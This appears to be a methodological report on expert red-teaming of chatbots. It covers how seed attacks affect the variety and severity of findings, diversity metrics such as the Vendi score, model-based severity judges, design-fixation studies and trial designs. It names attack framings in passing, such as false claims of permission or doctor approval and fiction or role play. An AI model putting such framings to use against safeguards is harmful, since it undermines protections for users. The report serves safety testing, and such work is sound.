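Seeding increased the number of severe failures the experts found by a quarter, but severe failures made up a smaller share of their successes. The seeds led to 20 more successes, and the 17 that were not severe lowered the average severity. An organiser who looked only at that average would conclude that seeds had made the experts' work worse.

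Averaging severity levels can also understate the most serious findings, because each level on Anthropic's draft scale is several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a level 4 finding is as serious as 125 level 1 findings. One level 4 finding and three level 1 findings would then be more than six times as serious in total as four level 2 findings, but their average level would be lower (1.75 against 2).

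A better figure to report is the number of severe findings per expert hour:

severe findings per hour = attempts per hour × P(success) × P(severe given success)

If each attempt takes 15 minutes, the unseeded experts produce 4 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.48 severe findings per hour, and the seeded experts produce 4 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.60. But if reading the seed raises the time per seeded attempt to 20 minutes, the seeded rate falls to 0.45, slightly below the unseeded rate. The two rates are equal when a seeded attempt takes 18 minutes and 45 seconds.

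Scoring also takes expert time. Suppose two experts spend ten minutes each scoring every success, and attempts take 15 minutes in both groups. Both groups then spend 25 hours on attacks, but scoring takes about 13 hours for the unseeded group and 20 for the seeded group. With scoring time included, the unseeded group produces 0.31 severe findings per hour and the seeded group 0.33, so the advantage of seeds shrinks from 25% to about 6%.

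Organisers should report all three factors alongside the rate, because a low success rate and a low share of severe findings need different fixes. They should also count near-copies of a finding as one and report a confidence interval. If two sets of 100 independent attempts produce 12 and 15 severe findings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +12 percentage points.

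### Whether models can score severity

If models could score severity reliably, experts could spend more time on attacks. The case for using models this way has become stronger. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which presents an attack on models that handle images as well as text, used GPT-4o to score severity. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the average human rating. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers checked 80 replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash had classed as safe or unsafe, in a sample weighted towards hard cases, and agreed with it on 91% of them.

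Neither check settles the question for specialised harms. The human raters in *PAST2HARM* had backgrounds in AI safety research, so they might have missed the same technical errors as the model. The rank correlation shows only that the judge puts replies in a similar order to the raters. The judge could rate everything one level too high and still get the same correlation. The second check covered only whether replies were safe or unsafe, which is easier to decide than how severe they are.

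Agreement was weaker when domain experts did the checking. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether a simulated counsellor's replies were harmful in 100 conversations about mental health. A model's verdicts matched theirs in 78% to 87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most replies are harmful. If an expert and a model each labelled 88% of the replies harmful at random, they would agree about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²).

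The paper describes the alignment as strong, but by its own criteria this kappa is "fair". The two experts also gave only yes-or-no answers, which the researchers compared with whether the model's severity score was 2 or higher. The check therefore doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a 3 from a 5.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that model judges recognise refusals well but tend to overrate replies that promise step-by-step instructions and then give none. An expert would give such a reply a 0 for completeness. A better prompt may correct this, but it can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. If the judge and the target model make the same error about a chemical, the judge will mark a useless recipe as accurate.

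GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind the models in the FAR.AI tests, so a newer judge may do better. Researchers could test this by having two experts and the newer model score the same findings on the full scale, then comparing the model's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with each other. A kappa of 0.4 between the model and an expert would be poor if the experts reached 0.8 with each other, but respectable if they reached only 0.45.

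Until then, experts can write the grading standard for models to apply. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety, grades replies this way. It has more than 1,010 expert-written harmful prompts, each with its own rubric, and a panel of models grades the replies.

In a seeded exercise, a model could sort the successes before experts score them. Suppose it marked 25 of the 60 seeded successes as possibly severe. Two experts could score those 25 and seven chosen at random from the other 35, which would take under 11 hours of their combined time instead of 20. If one of the seven proved severe, the best estimate would be that five of the 35 are severe, and the experts should then read the remaining 28.

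## Measuring the diversity of attacks

To judge whether seeds narrow what experts try, an organiser has to look at a whole set of attacks, and the answer depends on which differences the organiser counts. Experts may stay close to their seeds in one respect but move far from them in another.

### Four kinds of diversity

Attacks can differ in wording, strategy, topic and the failure they cause. Suppose a library has a chatbot that recommends novels and must never give away an ending. Three testers each make ten successful attacks on it.

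| Tester | The ten attacks | Wording | Strategies | Novels | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Each claims, in new words, that the librarian has given permission | Varied | 1 | 10 | 1 (gives away the ending) |
| Ben | He asks for a quiz, a sequel, a translation of the last page and so on, always for the same detective story | Varied | 5 | 1 | 1 (gives away the ending) |
| Carla | The same short question with a different title each time | Nearly identical | 1 | 10 | 3 (gives away the ending, makes one up, insults the author) |

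Ben used more strategies than Ana but covered fewer topics. Carla found the most kinds of failure, but her wording varied the least, so she would rank last if diversity were measured by wording alone.

Automated methods show similar trade-offs. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that methods built around topics often reuse fixed templates, while methods without assigned topics tend to cover few topics. According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), attacks with very different embeddings may not differ in style or type of harm. *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests AI agents, therefore scores the failures it confirms separately by consequence, method of attack and where the attacker planted the instructions.

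### The main measures

The simplest measures compare wording. Deng and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which measures how many words the attacks share, and subtracted it from 1.

Embeddings allow a broader comparison. The cosine distance between two attacks is 1 minus their cosine similarity. For n attacks with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the *mean pairwise distance* is the average over all pairs:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

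The *distance to the nearest seed* is the smallest cosine distance between an attack and any seed the expert has seen. The calculation should include seeds from earlier tasks, since an expert can copy those too.

The organiser can measure diversity without embeddings by counting the different strategy labels, but a count gives a strategy used once as much weight as one used fifty times. Entropy takes the proportions into account. If pₖ is the share of attacks that use strategy k, the entropy is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, and e^H is the *effective number* of strategies. Two strategies used equally often have an effective number of 2. If one of them accounts for nine attacks out of ten, the effective number is 1.4.

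*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used a model to sort attacks into 35 tactics. For an attacker trained on its own, 214 of 248 attacks (86%) put the request inside a detailed story, and the rest were spread over many other tactics. The effective number of tactics was 1.9, compared with 4.6 for an attacker trained together with a defender. A plain count would have given the tactics the first attacker barely used the same weight as the one it used most.

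The *Vendi score* extends the effective number to attacks without labels. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table K that holds the similarity of every pair of attacks, with 1s on the diagonal. They divide K by n and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set along one independent direction of variation. The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all the attacks are identical and one eigenvalue is 1, to n, when the attacks have nothing in common and every eigenvalue is 1/n. If similarity is 1 for two attacks with the same strategy label and 0 otherwise, the score equals the effective number of strategies.

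### Ten attacks with the same mean distance

Suppose a set of ten attacks has two groups of five. Attacks in the same group are 0.1 apart, and attacks in different groups are 0.9 apart. There are 20 pairs within groups and 25 between them, so the mean distance is (20 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.9) / 45 = 0.544. A set in which every attack is 0.544 from every other has the same mean.

The Vendi score is 2.9 for the two groups and 5.9 for the evenly spread set. With similarity equal to 1 minus distance, the two groups have one eigenvalue of 0.51, one of 0.41 and eight of 0.01, while the evenly spread set has one of 0.51 and nine of about 0.054. The table adds a set of five pairs, also with distances of 0.1 within pairs and 0.9 between them.

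| Ten attacks | Mean pairwise distance | Mean distance to the nearest other attack | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of five | 0.544 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Evenly spread | 0.544 | 0.544 | 5.9 |
| Five pairs | 0.811 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

If seeds drew experts towards two strategies far apart from each other, the mean pairwise distance between attacks might not change. The distance from each attack to its nearest neighbour shows that there are near-copies, but not whether they form two groups or five.

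Friedman and Dieng found the same problem in real data. When they compared programs that generate molecules, one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity. It ranked last by Vendi score because it had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures more systematically. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, in how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or in how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure ranked the collections in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three kinds of difference, and they advise against using it. The average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77 for the Vendi score, 0.82 for a measure based on the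 distance to the nearest other text, and 0.88 for graph entropy, the best measure, which is calculated from a network of the texts. The ranking of the better measures may not carry over to expert red teaming, because the test varied topics rather than strategies and an expert exercise may produce only a hundred attacks.

### Baselines for similarity to a seed

Slack and colleagues reported an average similarity of 0.52 between seeded conversations and their seeds but gave no baseline, so it is unclear how much of that similarity comes from the shared topic.

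*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a shared request and a shared strategy each matter, using attacks based on 50 harmful requests. The ranges below cover two embedding models and two lists of strategies.

| What the two attacks share | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Request and strategy | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| Request only | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Strategy only | 0.35 to 0.40 |

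Changing the request lowered similarity much more than changing the strategy did. A similarity of 0.52 could therefore mean that experts applied a copied strategy to a different kind of malware. The table's figures can't serve as the missing baseline for that trial, though, because the texts and probably the embedding model were different.

An organiser can calculate a baseline from the exercise itself by averaging the similarity between each seed and the unseeded attacks on the same topic. The *excess similarity* is the similarity between the seed and its seeded attacks minus this baseline. If there are too few unseeded attacks, the organiser can instead compare each seeded attack with seeds on the same topic that its author never saw. The organiser can then reassign the seeds at random many times to see how large an excess would arise by chance.

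Software can also remove the topic from the embeddings before measuring diversity, as Beutel and colleagues did in 2024. When Song and colleagues pooled attacks on all requests, an older automated attacker called ADV-LLM had a diversity score of 0.305, and the team's own attacker had 0.372. After the team removed the request from the embeddings, ADV-LLM's score fell to 0.004 and their own attacker's to 0.363, so nearly all of ADV-LLM's apparent diversity had come from the list of requests. The team's attacker had an advantage on this measure because its training rewarded differences that remained after removing the request. The method also needs many labelled attacks to learn which part of an embedding reflects the request, so a few dozen expert conversations may be too few.

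### Length, embedding model and sample size

Text length can have a large effect on measured diversity. Before any training, Tava found a mean distance of about 0.25 among the shortest third of pairs of attacks and about 0.20 among the longest third, so a difference in length alone could look like a 20% loss of diversity. This matters for seeded tasks because an expert who receives a long transcript may write a longer conversation. Organisers should compare attacks of similar length and embed only the tester's messages, since the model's replies can be much longer than the attack.

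The choice of embedding model can also affect how well a metric measures diversity. Su and colleagues tested mean pairwise distance with three models designed to capture meaning. It was reasonable at detecting how many topics a collection covered with one model, but weak with the other two. A model designed to capture writing style could not measure diversity of meaning at all. Before an exercise, an organiser can test a model on a few pairs of attacks whose strategies are known. If the model places two wordings of one strategy no closer together than two different strategies on the same topic, it is unsuitable.

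Larger sets also tend to have higher Vendi scores. If the evenly spread set had 20 attacks instead of ten, still 0.544 apart, its score would rise from 5.9 to 9.2. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the underlying entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. But *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that with some common similarity functions, the score had not converged at the sample sizes people normally use. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of equal size.

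The same applies to counts of strategies. Suppose seeded experts have 60 successes that use eight strategies, with 30, 15, 8, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 successes each, and unseeded experts have 40 successes that use seven. The seeded group found one more strategy, but 40 successes drawn at random from its 60 would contain only 6.6 strategies on average, slightly fewer than the unseeded group found. Ecologists call this calculation *rarefaction* and use it to compare numbers of species. Song and colleagues used it to compare automated attackers at equal numbers of successes. Rarefaction does not estimate how many strategies nobody has found yet.

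### All attempts or successes only

Diversity among all attempts shows how the experts searched, and diversity among successes shows which kinds of working attacks they found. The two can differ a lot because failed attacks are easy to vary. Friedman and Dieng warn that even random noise can get a high Vendi score. Song and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they rewarded their attacker for diversity even when its attacks failed. Its diversity across all attempts rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but its success rate on the first try fell from 67% to 41%.

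Measuring only successful attacks can make a search look narrower than it was. If experts try six strategies and the model resists five of them, their successes will all look alike even though they searched widely, and the developer will have learned that the model resisted five strategies. If the experts had tried only the strategy that worked, they could have produced the same successes, but the developer would not know how the model handles the other five. An organiser who wants to detect narrowing should therefore look first at all attempts, and then at successes to see whether any narrowing reduced the number of distinct findings.

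### One expert or the whole team

A team's attacks can be diverse even if each member uses only one strategy. In the following invented cases, four experts make 12 attacks each, and each expert splits them equally among their own strategies.

| Case | Effective number of strategies per expert | Effective number for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert uses three strategies that nobody else uses | 3 | 12 |
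| Each expert copies one seed, and all the seeds differ | 1 | 4 |
| All the experts copy the same three seeds | 3 | 3 |

The last two cases produce similar figures for the team but need different remedies. Experts who each copy one seed need encouragement to move away from it, while experts who all copy the same seeds need to be given different seeds.

If each expert contributes the same number of attacks, the team's effective number of strategies is the per-expert effective number (the exponential of the experts' average entropy) multiplied by a factor that measures how much the experts differ. This factor ranges from 1, when all experts use the same strategies in the same proportions, to the number of experts, when no two experts share a strategy. Friedman and Dieng prove a corresponding rule for the Vendi score when groups are completely dissimilar.

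A pooled mean distance shows very little about how diverse each expert's attacks are. If 13 experts make ten attacks each, only 585 of the 8,385 pairs of attacks (7%) come from the same expert. Even if seeds halved the distances between each expert's own attacks, the pooled mean would fall by only about 3.5%, assuming all distances were about equal beforehand. The organiser should calculate the measure for each expert separately, average the results, and report the team's pooled figure next to them.

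### A small set of measures

Four measures cover most of what an organiser needs in order to compare seeded with unseeded tasks.

| Measure | Calculated on | Possible sign of narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of strategies, per expert and for the team | All attempts, then successes, in equal numbers | Lower for seeded tasks |
| Number of distinct failures | Equal numbers of successes | Lower for seeded tasks |
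| Excess similarity to the expert's own seed | Seeded attempts | Clearly above zero |
| Vendi score, per expert and for the team | Equal numbers of attempts of similar length | Lower for seeded tasks |

Excess similarity needs the most care to interpret, because an expert asked to extend a seed should stay close to it. The Vendi score needs no labels, so the organiser can calculate it during the exercise. It is best to choose the measures and the embedding model before the exercise, since trying several and reporting the most favourable results would make almost any exercise look diverse.

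People should label the strategies by hand, at least for a sample of the attacks. One version of Beutel and colleagues' attacker did well on traditional measures of diversity, but when they read its attacks, they saw that it often relied on a small set of tactics. Tava's software assigned each attack to the nearest of seven descriptions using the same embedding model that measured diversity, so the labels were not an independent check. Tava also notes that nobody labelled the strategies by hand, and that reworded copies of one template can escape a test for near-duplicates.

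The labels depend on the list of strategies. Tava used seven strategies, while Song and colleagues used 397, so their counts are not comparable. An organiser should settle the list before the exercise, but allow new strategies to be added, and should allow several labels per attack because attacks often combine ideas. Two people should label each attack in the sample without knowing whether it had a seed. If they often disagree about whether two attacks share a strategy, the organiser should clarify the definitions before anyone relies on an effective number calculated from the labels.

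## How seeds can narrow the search

A measure such as the Vendi score can show that seeded attacks are less varied than unseeded ones. The organiser also needs to know why, because each cause has a different remedy. At least four causes are plausible, and several can occur in the same exercise.

### Four causes and their signs

Experts may imitate the seeds they read. After reading a conversation in which a customer claims that a doctor has approved the dose, a pharmacist may write more attacks that use the same claim. This is hard to tell from good judgement, since he may be reusing the strategy because it works. The clearest sign of imitation is a copied detail that serves no purpose. If the customer in the seed is buying for a neighbour, and the customers in the pharmacist's attacks keep buying for neighbours, he is copying the seed. An organiser could test for this by giving half the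 experts a version of the seed with a neighbour and the other half a version with a colleague, then comparing how often each detail appears in the two groups' attacks.

The search can also narrow before any expert sees a seed, because the stock of attacks holds only failures that earlier testers could reach and recognise. If 40% of the chatbot's failures are ones only a pharmacist would notice, a stock from generalists will contain almost none of them, however large it is. An expert may still get from a seed to such a failure, as the pharmacist did with the cold remedy, but nothing in the stock points to it. The sign of this narrowing is a kind of failure that appears in customers' complaints or in the work of unseeded experts, but in neither the stock nor the seeded attacks.

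Experts who receive the same seeds may try similar attacks, even if each expert works as inventively as before. The organiser can check whether pairs of experts who saw the same seeds write more similar attacks than pairs who saw different seeds on the same subject. If they do, the shared seeds are the likely reason.

Finally, making small changes to a seed may be the easiest way to earn a bonus or meet a target. Suppose an expert earns $50 per successful attack. Changing the name of the medicine takes five minutes and works 80% of the time, which pays $480 an hour. Trying a new approach takes an hour and works 25% of the time, which pays $12.50 an hour. Few people would keep looking for new approaches on those terms. The sign of this problem is a long run of small edits, with a rising success rate and hardly any new failures, and the run ends when the organiser pays by the hour instead.

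Weidinger and colleagues argue that red teamers drift towards familiar or easy weaknesses anyway, and that rewards for quick results make this worse. Anthropic's crowdworkers reused their own templates without having seen any seeds, and a seed would have given them a template that already worked. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, incentives ranged from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

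### Design fixation

Much of the experimental evidence on imitation comes from engineering design. In 1991 Jansson and Smith gave designers problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of them also saw a picture of an existing solution. Features of the picture then appeared unusually often in their designs across four different problems, according to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*. Some of these features were deliberate mistakes that contradicted the brief. Designers copied them even when they were instructed not to, according to *Studying design fixation with a computer based task*. Copying these known flaws is hard to explain as a sensible reuse of useful features.

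Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One proposed explanation is that people fixate more readily on an example that uses principles familiar from their own discipline. If so, a security engineer might stay closer to a seed that exploits a coding error than a physician would.

Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, tested people who might be expected to resist fixation, mostly academics who taught or researched engineering design. Participants had 45 minutes to invent devices for shelling peanuts in places without electricity, with a prize for the most solutions. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups and analysed the work of 31. One group of 12 saw an example, a petrol-driven press that was costly and likely to damage the nuts. A control group of 9 saw no example.

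The group given the example produced fewer ideas than the control group and reused more of the example's features. The reported test statistic corresponds to a very large difference in the number of ideas, about 1.3 standard deviations, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 2.2. The participants were only partly aware of the example's influence.

Another 10 participants saw the press along with a list of energy sources, some analogies and a functional description of the problem. Linsey and colleagues conclude that this material reduced fixation. This group copied less on average than the group that saw only the press, but the differences had p-values of 0.08 or 0.09. The evidence that the added material reduces fixation is therefore weaker than the evidence that seeing the press causes it.

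Examples lead people to copy, but they can also improve people's ideas. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories and closer to the examples, but their ideas were also more novel. The more people copied, the better their solutions tended to be. Sio and colleagues describe this as a narrower and deeper search, and found that it worked best when people saw a single, uncommon example.

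An expert who searched in this way would find worse failures of fewer kinds. That suits an organiser who wants to know how serious a known weakness is, but not one who is exploring a new model. Uncommon examples are also more useful to experts, which is a reason to be wary of seeds from a trained attacker that has settled on fiction and role play, since most experts will already know those techniques.

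Examples don't always have these effects. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with a similar design, found that their methods and results varied greatly. *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) cites brain imaging studies in which examples stimulated people's creativity, and proposes that only some types of example restrict it.

### Better stories that resemble one another

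Studies of AI writing assistance more closely resemble a seeded exercise, where many people receive material from one source. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone, with the option of requesting one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of requesting up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing how they had been written.

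| Compared with writing alone | Up to one AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| Similarity to an AI idea (0 to 100) | +4.3 points | +4.1 points |

The stories were better on average but more similar to one another. The increase in similarity was small in absolute terms, but it was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores for stories written alone.

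Doshi and Hauser's comparison of stories with AI ideas includes the kind of baseline that Slack and colleagues did not report. They paired each story written without AI ideas with an AI idea on the same topic that its writer had never seen. The average similarity was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and access to AI ideas raised it only to 0.87.

Each time the writers requested an idea, they got a new one, but their stories still became more alike, presumably because all the ideas came from GPT-4. An organiser who gives every expert a different seed from one automated attacker may have the same problem. Using several attackers might not solve it. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Wenger and Kenett, who gave the same creative tasks to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average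 person, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

Later reviews confirm the direction of Doshi and Hauser's result but differ on its size. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people working alone, and in the studies that measured diversity, their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, found a smaller loss of diversity across 61 results from 19 studies. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports a loss of 0.33 standard deviations from the same number of studies and results.

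If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, a loss of 0.33 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen AI user's work is more conventional than a randomly chosen non-user's about 59% of the time. With a loss of 0.86, this rises to 73%. If AI made no difference, it would be 50%.

The newer review also found that the loss was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than in open-ended tasks like listing uses for a paperclip. Red teaming is closer to solving a defined problem, since the expert has to make a particular model fail in a particular way. The review also found signs, from only a few studies, that people's ideas stayed more alike in later tasks, after they had stopped using AI. If seeds have a similar effect, experts would also try a narrower range of attacks in their unseeded tasks, and comparing those tasks with the seeded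 ones would understate the loss.

People can miss how much examples influence them, so the influence needs to be measured as well as self-reported. Doshi and Hauser's writers rated their own stories about the same with or without AI ideas, although readers saw a difference, and the design academics noticed only part of their own fixation. This is a reason to be cautious about what practitioners told Deng and colleagues, which was that AI suggestions had led them in new directions.

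### How far experts resemble designers and writers

Experts are probably subject to the same influence, since design academics fixated in less than an hour. But those academics did not specialize in peanut shelling, whereas a physician who attacks a medical chatbot has years of cases to draw on. In Doshi and Hauser's study, AI ideas barely improved the story ratings of the writers who scored highest on a separate creativity test. Experts with plenty of their own ideas might likewise gain little from seeds. The study's finding is about ratings, however, and a well-rated story can still resemble the others.

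An attacker also learns within seconds whether the model refused, while a designer with a flawed sketch may never find out that it wouldn't work. This feedback will probably stop experts from repeatedly copying features that make their attacks fail, which is the harmful kind of imitation that Jansson and Smith observed. But it will probably also encourage them to keep copying features that work, the kind of imitation that produces thirty versions of one attack.

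Time could also matter. Someone with 45 minutes, or with eight sentences to write, may never exhaust the first idea, while an expert with several days probably will and may then move on. None of the studies of examples described here lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

The experiments on design and writing are good evidence that seeds can narrow a search, but they are little help in estimating by how much, because a loss of 0.33 or 0.86 standard deviations in the variety of stories can't be converted into a number of missed failures.

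### What fuzzing adds

Software testers use a different kind of seed, the few sample files that a *fuzzer* starts from. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs in another program. It changes some of the files' bytes at random, sends the target large numbers of these altered files and records any crash. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the target's code each file causes to run, and keep the files that reach new code as starting points for further changes.

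The samples largely determine which code the fuzzer can reach. Suppose an image viewer opens both JPEG and PNG files, but the fuzzer has only JPEG samples. The viewer runs its PNG code only if a file begins with the eight bytes that start every PNG. Random changes would produce those bytes once in 2⁶⁴ tries, which would take about 58 million years at 10,000 tries a second. With a single PNG sample, the fuzzer can reach that code immediately.

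Feedback can make up for a missing sample. Suppose the viewer checks one byte at a time, and the fuzzer can detect each correct byte and always changes the right one. The fuzzer then needs only about 2,000 tries (8 bytes × 256 possible values). An expert gets some similar feedback when a chatbot's refusals become less firm.

A set of seed attacks that all involve adult overdoses is like a fuzzing corpus that contains only JPEG files. A thousand more would add little, while one conversation about a child could reveal chatbot behaviour that nobody had tested. Fuzzing seeds are usually ordinary files that the program handles correctly, chosen because they exercise different parts of the code. Red-teaming seeds are successful attacks, so they direct experts to areas where someone has already found a failure. Organisers could also borrow from fuzzing by giving experts ordinary conversations on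 neglected subjects, such as a parent asking about a fever.

People search differently from fuzzers. A fuzzer can only move away from its samples by changing them, but a pharmacist can think of children's doses without intermediate steps, so a poor set of samples limits people much less. However, people can get attached to an example or work for a bonus, and they lose far more time to near-copies. A fuzzer that wastes 99% of its tries still makes 100 useful ones a second, whereas an expert who spends 15 minutes on each attack has 32 tries in a working day.

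Fuzzing is also easier to measure than red teaming. Its users can tell how much of the code has never run, and a crash is usually obvious. There is no complete list of the ways a chatbot could harm someone, so an organiser can't calculate what share the experts have reached.

### How seeds can widen the search

Anyone arguing against seeds has to compare seeded search with what experts do without seeds. Unseeded experts search unevenly, because they bring habits from their training, their last project and whatever they have read about attacking models.

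Weidinger and colleagues provide some evidence of how much testers can miss without seeds. They combined conversations from three red-teaming exercises with conversations that users of a real system had flagged because the model behaved badly, and grouped them all into 20 clusters. One cluster consisted of requests for advice and recommendations.

| Source of the conversations | In the advice cluster | Share |
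|---|---|---|
| Flagged by real users | 954 of 3,165 | 30% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 20 of 3,767 | 0.5% |
| Exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention | 16 of 3,883 | 0.4% |
| Weidinger and colleagues' own testers | 52 of 3,976 | 1.3% |

Nearly a third of users' complaints concerned an area that red teamers had hardly tested. The groups are not strictly comparable, because users may flag a reply that is merely unhelpful, while the red teamers had instructions to look for particular harms. Most of the red teamers were also not experts. Even so, a few seeds from users' complaints would have directed the testers to this area, which seeds drawn only from earlier red teaming would have mostly missed.

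Slack and colleagues' map of the GPT-4 trial suggests that some automated seeds may have done the same for its experts. The seeds that differ most from an expert's own work may be the most valuable.

Seeds can also spare experts from rediscovering what the organiser already knows. Suppose that unseeded experts make one finding an hour and 60% of their findings are already in the stock, so they add 0.4 new findings an hour. Seeded experts working at the same speed would add more, 0.5 an hour, even if half of their findings were near-copies of a seed. The organiser can measure the share of repeats in each group by matching that group's findings against the stock.

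A list of known attacks could save this effort without inviting imitation if experts could avoid what is on it, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Linsey and colleagues describe experiments by Ward and others in which people told to avoid solutions like the examples produced ideas about as similar to the examples as people who were not told this. In a study by Chrysikou and Weisberg, however, instructions did cancel the effect of Jansson and Smith's examples. According to Linsey and colleagues, those instructions pointed out an example's shortcomings and told people not to focus on them.

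### Which account is more likely

Overall, the evidence best fits a trade-off in which seeds make individual attacks better but the collection of attacks less varied. That pattern appears with pictures of coffee cups, with story ideas from GPT-4, and in reviews covering dozens of experiments. The direct evidence that seeds widen the search is limited to a map judged by eye and eleven practitioners' comments about a tool. The proposed mechanism is sound, though, and the record of what red teamers overlook without seeds makes the claim more credible.

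Slack and colleagues' finding of no significant difference in diversity is only weak evidence against narrowing, because the trial was small. If each expert contributes one diversity score, a trial with 13 experts per group has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 1.1 standard deviations. The AI studies' two estimates are smaller, at 0.86 and 0.33 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting losses of those sizes, a trial would need about 22 and 141 experts per group, respectively.

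Seeds are most likely to narrow the search when they are common attacks from a single source, every expert sees the same ones, and pay depends on success. They are more likely to widen it when each expert gets one or two unusual ones, drawn from users' complaints or from a field the expert would not have considered. The effect of the number of seeds is less clear than the effect of their source, because Sio and colleagues found that fewer examples worked better, while Doshi and Hauser's writers did best with up to five.

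A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning experts to work with no seeds, a set of seeds shared by their whole group, or a different set for each expert. All would get the same hours and hourly pay. The main result should be the number of distinct failures each group finds that were not already in the stock, confirmed by experts who don't know which group found them. Similarity to the seed would be secondary, since an attack can resemble its seed and still reveal something new.

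| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both seeded groups find more new failures than the unseeded group | Seeds widen the search, even if individual attacks resemble them |
| Only the group with individual seeds finds more | Seeds help, but sharing them wastes the gain |
| Both seeded groups find fewer, and their attacks repeat irrelevant details from the seeds | Experts imitate what they see |
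| The unseeded group finds whole kinds of failure that neither seeded group finds | The stock steers experts away from what earlier testers missed |

To test the effect of pay, the organiser would need a separate comparison in which some seeded experts earn a bonus for each success and others do not. If only the experts with a bonus produced long runs of small edits, the organiser could keep the seeds and change the payment terms.

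## Dividing expert time between seeded and unseeded work

If seeds make individual attacks better but the collection less varied, an organiser will usually want some expert hours with seeds and some without. The organiser then has to decide who works without seeds, when, and for how long.

### Why unseeded work comes first

Once an expert has seen a seed, it can influence the rest of their work. After the pharmacist reads the conversation about the false approval, he knows that trick for the rest of the exercise, and he may not be able to tell which of his later ideas came from it. Statisticians call this *carry-over*. Some drug trials give each patient two treatments in turn, with a break in between so that the first drug can leave the body, but a break of a few days won't make an expert forget an attack that worked.

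When experts do their unseeded hours first, seeds can't influence that work, and it affects the seeded hours only through practice and tiredness. Seeds can influence any unseeded work that follows them, which is one reason the 52% success rate that Slack and colleagues reported for unseeded tasks in their seeded group is hard to interpret.

Seeds can also reach experts by accident, through a shared log of findings or a chat over lunch. An organiser who wants some hours to stay unseeded should keep the log from the experts working those hours and ask them beforehand which attacks they already know.

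### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it costs | Does it allow a fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate seeded and unseeded groups | Carry-over into the unseeded work | Many experts, because skill varies so much | Yes, if chance decides who joins which group and the groups are large enough |
| Unseeded work first, seeds later | Carry-over, and differences in skill between groups | Less time to build on the seeds | Only if some experts continue without seeds |
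| Different seeds for each expert | A whole team following the same few seeds | More seeds to check and select | Not between seeded and unseeded work, but it shows how far experts follow their own seeds |
| A cap on attacks per strategy | Long runs of near-copies | Labelling during the exercise, and some promising attacks cut short | No, because the cap hides the behaviour that the organiser wants to measure |

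The simplest comparison is between separate groups of seeded and unseeded experts. If there are few experts, the organiser can first give them a short unseeded test, pair those with similar scores, and toss a coin to decide which expert in each pair gets the seeds. This makes it less likely that one group gets all the good attackers, but reliably detecting a difference as small as the six points in the GPT-4 trial would still take about a thousand independent tasks per group.

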